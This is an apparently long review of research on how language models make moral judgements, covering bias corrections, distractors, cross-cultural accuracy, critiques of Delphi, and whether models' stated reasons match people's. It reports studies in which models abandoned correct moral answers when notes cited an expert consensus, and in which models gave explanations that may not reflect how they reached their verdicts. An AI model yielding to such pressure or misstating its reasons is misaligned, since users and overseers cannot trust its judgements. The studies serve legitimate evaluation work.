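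Researchers can also measure a model's bias towards yes or no on a set of questions and subtract it. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* reports that this correction removed the bias and made the answers more accurate. The questions were factual, so the correction would need to be tested on moral ones.

Averaging a model's answers over paraphrases of a question can't remove an error that affects every version. If an unpleasant story before the question shifts the model's answer, it can shift the answers to all the paraphrases too. Omission bias also remains, because rewording a question doesn't change which option involves doing something.

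Letting a model reason before it answers has had mixed results. In the distractor study, which tested this with Qwen3-4B on 50 clear choices, an unpleasant text reduced the probability of the better option by 7.4 points without reasoning and by 1.2 points with it. Sauter and Schirmer found that reasoning made only a marginal difference to how models responded to relevant changes.

Reasoning made models more likely to abandon correct moral answers under pressure. When Kim and Flanigan asked for one or two sentences of reasoning, the share abandoned rose from 37% to 51% across models, and from 13% to 34% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o could reason at length, notes citing experts changed 56% of its answers, compared with 10% without reasoning. The models often used the note as a premise. For example, one response was that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted and therefore morally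 acceptable.

The results may differ because a story about breakfast offers no argument for either answer, so a model that thinks about the question can ignore it, while a note that recommends an answer gives the model something to justify. The experiments also used different models. Most of those in the pressure study were not trained to reason at length, so current reasoning models might resist pressure better.

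Plain instructions can help, but not reliably. Shaw and colleagues told the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances, and repeated the test with clear choices. The table shows how much the probability of the better option fell after an unpleasant text.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.7 points | 31.1 points |
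| Gemma 3 4B | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.1 points | 0.8 points |

The instruction almost eliminated the problem in Qwen but had no effect on Llama, where the problem was worst. Such an instruction therefore needs to be tested on the model it will be used with.

Kim and Flanigan told their models not to follow a consensus unless the evidence supported it. This reduced the share of abandoned moral answers from 37% to 16%, and from 10% to 1% for Llama 3.1 70B. They consider the result disappointing because helpful corrections fell just as much. But the models' first answers to the moral questions were no better than guesses, so an equal fall was to be expected. On factual questions, where first answers were better than guesses, the instruction raised the ratio of helpful to harmful changes from 1.59 to 1.95. The instruction looks like a useful precaution for a judge that has to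 resist manipulation.

Researchers who can change a model's hidden states can also adjust how strongly it responds to context. Sauter and Schirmer computed the average difference in hidden state between changed and original dilemmas in Llama 3.1 8B. Subtracting this difference while the model was answering reduced its response to context, and subtracting enough of it reversed the response, so that the added context made the model less willing to break the rule. Adding the difference increased the response. The adjustment lowered scores on tests of general ability by one to three percentage points. Somebody still has to decide how much each kind of context should affect the model's answers.

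The simplest protection against distractors is to keep them out of the prompt. Shaw and colleagues suggest cutting a case down to its core facts before asking for a verdict. This would suit a moderator who reviews one complaint at a time. It is harder for an agent in a text adventure, where the room description may be the only sign that a lamp belongs to somebody else.

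## How accuracy varies across countries and social groups

So far, researchers have mostly compared models' judgements with those of Americans or English-speaking crowd workers. A model that predicts these people's opinions well may still be wrong about what people expect in Morocco or Denmark.

Everyday norms are broadly similar across societies. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing and eating, in 10 situations, such as a funeral and a bus ride. The ratings followed much the same order everywhere. Mälardalen University's summary of the research, *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), describes the similarities as much greater than the differences.

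The researchers also asked participants to choose between wrongs, such as causing somebody pain and being disloyal to one's kin. Societies that put protecting individuals ahead of loyalty, authority and purity had more permissive norms, especially for behaviour considered vulgar, but were relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. Sweden gave protecting individuals the highest priority and Ethiopia the lowest, and scores for this priority account for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness among 71 societies. Norms also change over time. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies with comparable ratings from two decades earlier, but flirting had become more acceptable in only four.

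A model that ranked actions in the order common across societies, ignoring which society was named, would look fairly accurate in almost every country. To find out whether a model captures how societies differ, researchers have to compare its estimates for the same action across societies.

### An early test on contested issues

*Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023) tested English-language models on two international surveys. The World Values Survey covers 19 topics, such as divorce and political violence, in 55 countries, and the Pew Research Center survey covers eight topics in 40 countries.

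For GPT-2 and GPT-3, they wrote pairs of opposite sentences, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is right" and the same sentence ending in "wrong", and compared how probable the model found the last word of each:

score = log P(last word of the approving sentence) − log P(last word of the disapproving sentence)

They averaged the scores from five such pairs. One pair was "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", which end in the same word. As printed, the formula measures how probable "justifiable" is after "always" or "never", but leaves out the probabilities of "always" and "never" themselves, so this pair probably added little except noise.

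GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with ratings by English-speaking crowd workers when no country was named, but only 0.41 with World Values Survey responses when countries were named. The topics explain part of the drop, because the crowd workers rated clear cases like killing people, while the survey asks about issues on which people disagree. The 0.41 may still overstate GPT-3's accuracy about individual countries, since it pools all topics and countries. A model that always scored violence below divorce would get a positive correlation even if it gave every country the same scores.

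The models were more accurate for rich Western countries than for other countries. GPT-3 rated wife-beating and political violence as more acceptable than survey respondents did in the other countries, and rated homosexuality and divorce as less acceptable than respondents did in rich Western ones. The errors about violence are more worrying, because a system that used GPT-3 as a normative prior would excuse violence in places where people condemn it.

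Ramezani and Xu then fine-tuned GPT-2 on answers from the World Values Survey. The table shows its correlation with people's ratings before and after fine-tuning, for each choice of data held back for testing.

| Held back | Survey ratings | Ratings by English-speaking crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.72 |
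| Whole topics | 0.29 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.70 |

Predicting views in unseen countries, where GPT-2's correlation was 0.76, was an easier test than predicting views on unseen topics, where it was only 0.51. For unseen countries, GPT-2 had already learned what people in 44 other countries thought about the same topics, and repeating their average would have worked fairly well. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-2 was more accurate for Western countries.

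Ramezani and Xu describe the lower scores in the last column as a trade-off between global and English-language norms. They may be right, but fine-tuning a model on narrow material often makes it worse at other things, and this material covers only 19 topics. Fine-tuning another copy on the American answers alone would show how much of the loss is related to culture.

These models are now very old. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) used the same two surveys to test 20 newer ones. The best models closely matched the survey answers, but accuracy was still higher for Western regions.

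### Estimating a country's values

A 2026 study by Zewail, Atari and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested how well models estimate a country's moral values. The researchers had questionnaire answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). Participants rated statements about care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex.

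They then asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They put each question to the models ten times, which produced 103,680 answers. To measure the overall error for a country, they treated the six averages as a point in space and calculated the distance between the models' point and people's:

distance = √(sum of the six squared errors)

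Suppose a model puts care 0.5 points too high and purity 0.5 points too low, and gets the other four values right. The distance is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, whereas the errors would cancel out in an average of all six values. But the distance doesn't show whether a model overstates or understates people's moral concern, so the researchers also looked at the direction of the errors.

The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in other countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries. Their estimates were furthest off for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Zewail, quoted by UMass Amherst (2026), says the models portray non-Western nations "as less morally concerned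 than they actually are".

The preprint *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* calls this stereotyping, meaning a systematic error about a group. The researchers found the same pattern with a second questionnaire, which covers 63 countries and seven forms of cooperation, such as helping family and returning favours.

Some of the error may instead come from how people use rating scales. In some countries, people agree more readily with questionnaire statements, which raises their scores on every value. A model that didn't allow for this would underestimate all six values, even if it correctly identified which ones matter most there. Its survey predictions would still be wrong, but because of how people fill in questionnaires. This can't be the full explanation, because the errors also differed between values.

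GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so the size of the errors may not apply to current ones. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro, so the finding doesn't rest on OpenAI's models alone. The questionnaire measures general values, which is a more important limitation for a normative prior. Two people who both think respect for authority matters may disagree about whether an employee can argue with her manager in a meeting.

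### Everyday actions in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested four newer models on specific actions, using the 150 scenarios from the 90-society survey. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating in each society, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. For each scenario, they checked whether the model's estimates varied between societies as much as people's ratings did, and whether the estimates were higher in the societies where people's ratings were higher.

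A model can correctly estimate which countries rate an action higher but not how much their ratings differ, or the reverse. Suppose people in three countries rate flirting at work −1, 0 and +1. Estimates of −0.4, 0 and +0.4 put the countries in the right order but make the differences less than half their true size. If the model instead estimates +1, 0 and −1, the amount of variation is right but the order is reversed.

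| | Differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation across societies | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.44 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies and were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given action. Sampling error explains little of this, although some scenarios had only a few dozen ratings per society. The researchers calculated that someone who knew the true averages would have reached a correlation of about 0.90. Within a society, the models spread their ratings of different scenarios more widely than people did, so their ratings don't vary too little in general.

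The average errors are all negative, so the models were too strict overall, which is the easiest problem to fix. Someone using GPT-5.4 in a particular society could ask local people to rate a few dozen scenarios, then add the average difference between their ratings and the model's to all its estimates. This would not correct errors specific to individual actions.

The models' knowledge varied widely between behaviours. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviour that people often called vulgar, perhaps because people write about it more explicitly. Another possible reason is that, in the survey, how vulgar a behaviour seemed depended mostly on the behaviour itself and hardly at all on where it happened. A rough idea of how conservative a country is may therefore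 be enough to estimate its norms about kissing, but it wouldn't help much with its norms about talking on the bus.

After the researchers corrected for models rating a society's scenarios too high or too low overall, the remaining errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77 depending on the model. Most of this advantage disappeared once they controlled for how unusual a society's norms were and how much its people's ratings differed between scenarios. Development is closely correlated with how much ratings differed, so the data can't fully separate the two. The study is therefore not enough to conclude that the models simply know more about rich countries.

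The evidence for an American default is clearer. When the researchers left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closer to their own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual answers. When the ratings were compared with what people in each society had said, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th. A model's default is therefore its own estimate of American norms, including any errors in that estimate.

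The survey is an imperfect standard because about 70% of the participants in the average society were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. To test whether the sampling could explain the low correlations, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general and compared its answers with those of the students in the survey. The correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

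### Asking in the local language

A model might judge Turkish norms more accurately in Turkish than in English, because much of its training text about Turkey was in Turkish. The researchers repeated part of the test for 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. For GPT-5, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.33, and the estimated differences between societies grew from 46% to 58% of their true size. For GPT-5.4, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.27, and the estimated differences grew from 41% to 72%.

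Larger differences between countries in a model's answers are an improvement only if they match the real differences. To check this, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The extra variation matched the real differences better in two of the four models. A model may simply imitate speakers of the language it is asked in, whichever country the question names.

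Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because participants in both countries used the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Many countries can also share a language, so a model can't infer from language alone which of them somebody lives in.

Zewail and colleagues found similar results for general values. According to Dolan, they surveyed another 4,666 people across nine countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral values in non-Western populations.

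*Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's answers in several languages with international values surveys. The answers varied with the language, but they matched people's values best in WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The model was strict about breaches of civic duty in every language. Its answers to personal and bioethical questions clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries, while its answers about political violence varied more between countries than people's did. A single correction for "Western bias" would therefore improve the model's answers on some topics and make them worse on others.

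### Danish dilemmas

Survey questions are short and the same for everyone. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) used longer problems from the Danish radio programme *Sara og Monopolet*, in which a panel of usually three well-known guests advises listeners. In one problem, a woman learns that her partner goes for walks with his ex-girlfriend, but only because she asked, and she wonders what to do.

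The researchers transcribed 347 episodes and extracted 3,023 dilemmas along with the panel's advice. They gave the models each dilemma in Danish, ending with a question such as "What should I do?", and let them answer freely. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, listed the options in each answer, and Gemma 3 27B matched them with the panel's. Gemma was also one of the models tested, and the researchers can't rule out that it favoured its own answers. The score averages two numbers: the shared recommendations divided by the total number of options on both lists, and the share of matched options on which the model and the panel took the same side.

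| | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 |

Odin's last place is surprising for a model from a Danish company. However, the ranking may reflect answer length more than knowledge of Denmark, because the scoring favours short answers. The average panel discussed about eight options. If a model shares three of them, it scores 3/13, or 0.23, on the first measure when it offers five options, and 3/20, or 0.15, when it offers twelve. Kostiuk and colleagues observe that Mistral Small gives shorter answers than the larger Mistral model, which tends to produce long lists.

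The scores are also not percentages of correct answers. Under the formula as printed, two identical lists of advice would score only 0.5 on the first measure if each option matched only its copy in the other list, so the average could not exceed 0.75.

The dataset is valuable because the problems are real and the models are less likely to have seen the answers, since the programme exists mainly as audio. But it has no panel from another country, so it can't show whether the models know less about Danish norms than about American ones. It also compares advice, and two people who agree that the partner's secrecy is wrong might still recommend different things. The guests were speaking on national radio, where people may keep unpopular opinions to themselves.

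### Differences within a country

A national average can misrepresent what particular groups in the country think. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) found in *Whose Norms?* that human judgements agreed less in same-country contexts than in culturally close or distant ones. They take this as evidence against giving each country one fixed label.

Galarnyk and colleagues asked participants how widely people would accept various rules of thumb, and compared the models' answers with those of different groups. The models' answers were closer to those of younger people and people with higher incomes. This result is plausible, but it needs a larger sample. The participants' most common answer was an unreliable standard even for the whole sample, and a group defined by age or income may have had only a dozen members judging each rule.

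Delphi probably agrees most with people like those represented in its training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes the Norm Bank as a record of its participants' views, and reports that the annotators who wrote the ETHICS scenarios lived in the United States, Canada and Britain. Kostiuk and colleagues note that Social Chemistry 101, which supplied most of the Norm Bank, describes everyday life among English speakers in North America. Delphi's 92.8% score from new crowd workers doesn't show how well it matches the views of other groups, unless those workers belonged to them.

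### Changing only the person

An *identity-swap test* keeps the action the same and changes who does it or who it is done to. If a model accepts "a man shouting at a waiter" more readily than "a woman shouting at a waiter", its verdict depends on gender.

Jiang and colleagues combined rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with a long list of identities, and tested whether Delphi's output agreed that each group should have each right. It nearly always did. The errors mostly concerned people who are poor or homeless, or who come from places such as North Korea. Delphi+ made fewer such errors.

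This test is fairly easy to pass, because a sentence that gives somebody a right sounds acceptable whoever the person is. A model could agree with every such sentence and still judge the same conduct differently depending on who did it. The public demo gave visitors racist and sexist answers, which shows that a good result on rights guarantees little about other questions. A harder test would use actions that could be judged either way, since prejudice can affect those judgements more.

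Rai and colleagues' dataset of broken norms allows a comparison by gender, because they wrote a male and a female version of every scenario. They changed names and family terms but kept the relationships between the characters the same. This takes some care, because changing only the husband to a woman in a sentence about a husband and wife would also make the couple same-sex.

Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. A model that judges women too harshly for swearing and men too harshly for crying may show no overall difference between women and men.

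A changed verdict may also be accurate. If people in some society condemn a woman for behaviour they would excuse in a man, a model that predicts their norms correctly should give two different answers. An identity-swap test therefore needs human ratings of both versions. The 90-society survey included questions about circumstances such as the gender of the person acting, and the answers would make a useful standard, although the published analysis leaves them out.

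Building a double standard into an agent may be a bad idea even if it accurately reflects local norms. If a clerk in a text game helps women less readily because the local norm allows it, the prior has worked as designed. The designer still has to decide whether the agent should follow such a norm, however accurate the model's judgements are.

### Training text, annotators and prompts

A model can misjudge a society's norms for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

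A model may judge a society's norms less accurately because its training text contains too little about that society, or too little by people who live there. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was not in English. Ramezani and Xu add that English descriptions of a country's norms may come from outsiders, so even a model trained on a large amount of text about the country can learn how Americans imagine it. Atari, quoted by Dolan, suggests that models may be more accurate for countries with a free press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. This fits the explanation, although such countries also tend to be rich and Western. The remedy is to train on more text by local people or, for a particular task, to fine-tune on local survey data.

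A model may misjudge a society's norms because its annotators came from somewhere else. This matters most for classifiers like Delphi and the *Goofus & Gallant* model, whose labels come from a narrow group of Americans and other English speakers. It can also affect chatbots, because companies train them on human ratings of their answers, and Atari thinks this training contributes to the distortion. Adding foreign text to the pretraining won't help if the final labels are still based on American manners. Developers would need annotators from the society in question, and should record who gave each label, since a majority vote discards the views of smaller groups.

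Comparing a chatbot with the pretrained model it came from would help to tell these causes apart. Errors the model makes before it is trained on human ratings must come from the text, and errors that appear only afterwards come from later training. The studies of national differences mostly used commercial chatbots, whose pretrained versions are not public, so they can't separate the two causes.

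The prompt is the easiest thing to change. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation of 107 countries in which telling a model whose culture to adopt reduced bias for 71% to 81% of them but not for the rest. Naming the society is worthwhile because the model will otherwise probably default to its idea of American norms. But a prompt can only bring out what the model has already learned. The four models in the 90-society test were given the society's name in every question, some of them in the local language too, and still missed most of the differences.

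## Whether matching verdicts rest on matching reasons

A model could correctly predict a society's opinion of every action and still be a poor guide to conduct, because the society might be mistaken. A model could also reach the right verdicts on familiar actions through a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar ones. Critics have raised both objections, the first soon after the release of Delphi, the model trained on 1.7 million crowd judgements.

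### From a description of opinion to a rule

Talat, Blix and colleagues argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi can at best reproduce a poll of the people whose judgements it learned from. A poll describes opinion, but Delphi responds to a new action with "It's rude" or "You shouldn't", which tells the reader how to behave without saying whose opinion it is. They conclude that a model that generates moral judgements can't avoid prescribing, whatever its creators intend.

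Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to guess the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that somebody could check. Talat and colleagues think that morality has no such answer, so treating the average view as correct is a category error. Hostility towards Roma people is the majority view in some parts of Europe, for example, and a model trained on judgements from there could inherit it.

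Jiang and colleagues present the variety of views in Delphi's training data as a strength. Conflicting judgements are useful for describing opinion, but somebody has to resolve the conflicts if the aim is to tell people what to do, and averaging resolves them without any discussion. Talat and colleagues point out that societies have changed their minds about slavery and homosexuality through open disagreement, and nobody can argue with Delphi. It is also unclear who should answer for Delphi's verdicts. A crowd worker can defend her own judgement, but Delphi combines many workers' judgements into new ones that perhaps none of them holds.

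Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is a model of descriptive ethics. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in the moral opinions of many people. Rawls later added principles of justice that can overrule a widely held belief, and he described moral thinking as going back and forth between opinions and principles. Delphi is meant to supply only the part that starts from opinions. Jiang and colleagues also argue that doing nothing has a downside, since AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, and regulation and human supervision can't catch every mistake. The demo's website carried a warning not to use Delphi's answers as advice.

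This is a good reply to the claim that predicting a moral judgement always amounts to making one. An anthropologist who predicts that a village will condemn a divorced woman has not condemned her. The comparison with the ox also fails when the task is to predict average opinion, because that average exists and a survey can measure it. Delphi could avoid part of the objection by answering "Most of the people asked would call this rude".

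However, the researchers did not always limit themselves to describing people's views. According to Talat and colleagues, three of the researchers marked the outputs that they themselves considered approximately correct, including advice not to drink coffee while pregnant. (American obstetricians accept moderate amounts.) A descriptive model is correct when it matches what people think, so the researchers should not have judged it by whether they agreed with it.

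The reply is much weaker when the verdicts steer a system. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi has served as a "value prior" for game-playing agents. One of these was GALAD, whose training gave less weight to actions that Delphi rated as bad. The calculation is the same whether P(bad) means "people disapprove of this" or "this is wrong", so the agent learns to avoid the action in both cases. Whoever builds such an agent has decided that it should follow majority opinion. At a segregated lunch counter, an accurate normative classifier would label breaking the seating rule non-normative, and an agent steered by it would help keep the rule in force.

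Calling Delphi descriptive therefore leaves the moral decision to the agent's designer, who may not realise there is one to make. In Rawls's terms, an agent steered by Delphi alone is guided by moral opinions but not by the principles that could overrule them. The later hybrid system added ten explicit rules to try to supply such principles.

Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that are safe without judging anything, as a seat belt is. This works for dangers that an engineer can foresee, but it is less helpful for an agent that can type almost anything into a text game, which is why researchers turned to language models.

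### Moral performance and moral competence

The other objection concerns how a model reaches its verdicts. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish *moral performance*, giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, for instance if a hospital used it to allocate organs.

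Suppose, for example, that one model judges how people treat their friends by whether they keep their promises, and another by whether they are polite.

| | Breaks a promise rudely | Breaks a promise politely | Keeps a promise rudely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that goes by promises | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| Model that goes by politeness | wrong | acceptable | wrong |

If everybody in a test set who breaks a promise is rude and everybody who keeps one is polite, a model that judges by promise-keeping and a model that judges by politeness will get identical scores. Their verdicts will differ only when somebody breaks a promise with a charming apology or keeps one rudely, and by then one of the models may already be in use.

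The *Nature* paper proposes several kinds of test. One uses new questions for which a familiar answer would be misleading, because models have probably read the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them. An example involves artificial insemination and a family in which the roles of father and half-brother overlap. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might mistake this for incest.

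Researchers should also repeat each scenario in different wordings and formats. The paper cites a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Researchers should vary both the details that matter morally and those that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week on which the lie is told makes no difference.

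The experiments on context described earlier partly test whether matching verdicts rest on matching reasons. Shaw and colleagues added irrelevant stories, and Sauter and Schirmer changed who the victims were. Making both kinds of change to the same scenarios would be more informative, because it would help distinguish a model that responds to what matters from one that responds to any change.

The DeepMind researchers don't think a clever test can deal with differences between cultures. They suggest the world may need a joint effort to develop separate evaluations for different societies.

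These tests can provide good evidence of what affects a model's verdicts, even though they still examine its answers and so arguably measure performance on better questions. If a verdict changes whenever the promise is removed and stays the same when the day of the week changes, promises probably affect it. May's view that current systems lack moral competence is harder to support, because he also says that researchers don't yet have tests for it, and without tests they can't show that it is missing.

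### Beyond verdicts

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Its counts show that the field relies heavily on verdicts.

| What the papers did | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Asked for verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Checked consistency over similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
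| Rated the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Tested whether users could steer the model towards another moral outlook | 13 |
| Tested whether the model knew when it needed more information | 3 |
| Tested whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts | 0 |

Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly all of the papers use scenarios in which a person has already picked out the facts that matter. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues make the same complaint in *Discerning What Matters*. The only possible exception in the review is Jiminy Cricket, whose agents had to work from the text of the games. Even there, RoBERTa, the model that judged the actions, received only a short sentence about each one.

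The complaint also applies to the three text worlds of Al Nahian and colleagues. Crowd workers wrote the sentences that the classifier judged, so they decided whether a sentence mentioned that a customer needed help. An agent that has to describe its own actions could leave out the customer's need, and then even a perfect judge of sentences would miss it.

Snoswell and colleagues also reject the idea that most moral questions have a correct answer. Reasonable people disagree about them, and combining their judgements can produce a contradiction. Suppose Tom stays away from a friend's party, and three people agree that this was wrong only if he had promised to come and had no good excuse.

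| | He had promised | He had no good excuse | It was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for calling the action wrong, and a majority also says it wasn't wrong. A model trained on majority verdicts and majority reasons would learn to give verdicts that contradict its reasons.

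They would ask models to be reasonable, as people ask of one another, rather than to give the correct answer. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. To test this, they suggest giving a model the full record of what an agent saw and did, not just the important moment, and checking whether the model notices that a moral issue has come up. They also suggest splitting a justification into steps and comparing each step with the work of human experts. They think models should be able to ask for missing facts, and users should be able to steer models, though not towards unreasonable verdicts.

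Their argument against correct answers is convincing when the question is what an agent ought to do, but it doesn't apply to a model that only predicts opinion. GPT-4.5's estimate for reading in church was too low, however reasonable the arguments for it. The proposed standard also needs somebody to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and people will disagree about that too.

Two of the three researchers have since helped to build a test of this kind. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, show models short videos filmed from a person's point of view. The models have to list the relevant facts, the reasons these provide and the actions that would be reasonable next. The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1, for actions (A), facts (F) and the links between facts, reasons and actions (S):

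score = ∛(A × F × S)

The models often suggested plausible actions and noticed relevant facts, but had trouble connecting an action with the right reasons. The score penalizes this fairly lightly. Human answers still scored 0.83 when the researchers kept the actions and facts but replaced the reasons with wrong ones, while GPT-5.4, following the annotators' instructions, scored only 0.55. A model could therefore improve a lot on this test without giving better reasons.

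### Comparing people's reasons with models' reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the reasons people and models gave for their judgements. Both judged 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five tasks, and explained why. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models.

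The three commercial models matched the majority of the annotators on 88% to 89% of items, and the open models on 79% to 86%. Two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. A fourth person would probably match the majority somewhat more often, perhaps on up to 93% of items, because a majority of three is less erratic than one person. This rough estimate assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. The best models are therefore about as good as another annotator or slightly worse.

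For actions judged wrong in the commonsense items, annotators and models chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of choices by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. If a person chooses harm and promise-keeping and a model chooses harm and respect, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33.

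The deontology items pair a duty with an excuse, and the annotators said whether the excuse was, for example, irrelevant or morally wrong. For the justice items, they chose one reason, such as that somebody deserved the treatment. For these single choices, the table gives the share of pairs that agreed.

| | Among people | Among commercial models | Among open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
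| Commonsense: principles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Deontology: principles | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Deontology: status of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Justice: reason | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that models often reach the same verdicts as people on different moral grounds, but a model's reasons differ from a person's only a little more than another person's do. The overlap in reasons was 0.35 between people and models and 0.42 among people, and on all four measures the figure for people and models is between 83% and 89% of the figure among people. Both overlaps look low next to the 88% agreement on verdicts.

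This gap may be smaller for the best models, because the last column combines all seven, including the weaker open ones. The paper doesn't report the overlap separately for items where the verdicts matched, so some of the gap may come from disagreement about the verdict. With five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, one person with unusual habits could noticeably affect the results.

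Although the commercial models come from three companies, they chose the same principles far more consistently than people did. The models in the survey studies also shared many of their errors. When two models give the same verdict for the same reason, their agreement supports the verdict less than agreement between two people would.

The researchers also counted how often each reason came up. Commercial models mentioned respect more often than the annotators did (26% of their choices on commonsense items, compared with 18%), while the annotators mentioned truthfulness and promises more often. The largest difference was in the deontology items, where annotators most often called an excuse irrelevant (38%), but both groups of models most often called it morally wrong (57% and 56%).

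In one item, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since a thief still has to pay the toll, but all the models called it morally wrong. The researchers think the models responded to the theft instead of the question. That is plausible here, but several models also chose "morally wrong" for someone who won't walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. They may have treated that option as meaning "a bad excuse". If so, part of the largest difference in the study comes from how the option was worded.

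How often a model agreed with people's verdicts was a poor predictor of how closely its reasons matched theirs. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict about equally often, but Gemini's choice of reasons differed from people's considerably more than Claude's did.

### Whether the stated reason made a difference

Machidon and colleagues note that they compared the reasons models express, which may not be the reasons that produced the verdicts. The models returned a verdict and a reason together, and the order of the fields in the paper suggests that the verdict came first. If so, the stated reason can't have influenced the verdict unless the model had reasoned about the case before answering.

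Models' stated reasons may also not show how they reached their verdicts. In experiments by Shaw and colleagues, an irrelevant story changed models' verdicts on Reddit disputes, but their explanations raised much the same concerns as before. In the models that Liga and colleagues examined, the same internal components contributed to judgements of both cruelty and bad manners, so two clearly different stated principles needn't reflect clearly different processing. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the annotators' choices may be no better as a record of how they decided.

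Researchers can check a model's stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. If a model says that an action is wrong because it breaks a promise, they can remove the promise and ask again with everything else unchanged. If the verdict stays just as severe, it was probably based on something else. This test needs many items because an action can be wrong for two reasons at once, but it would fill the empty last row in the review by Snoswell and colleagues.

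### When people find the reasons convincing

Other studies ask people to rate what models write. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Scientific American reports that 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The researchers wrote that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

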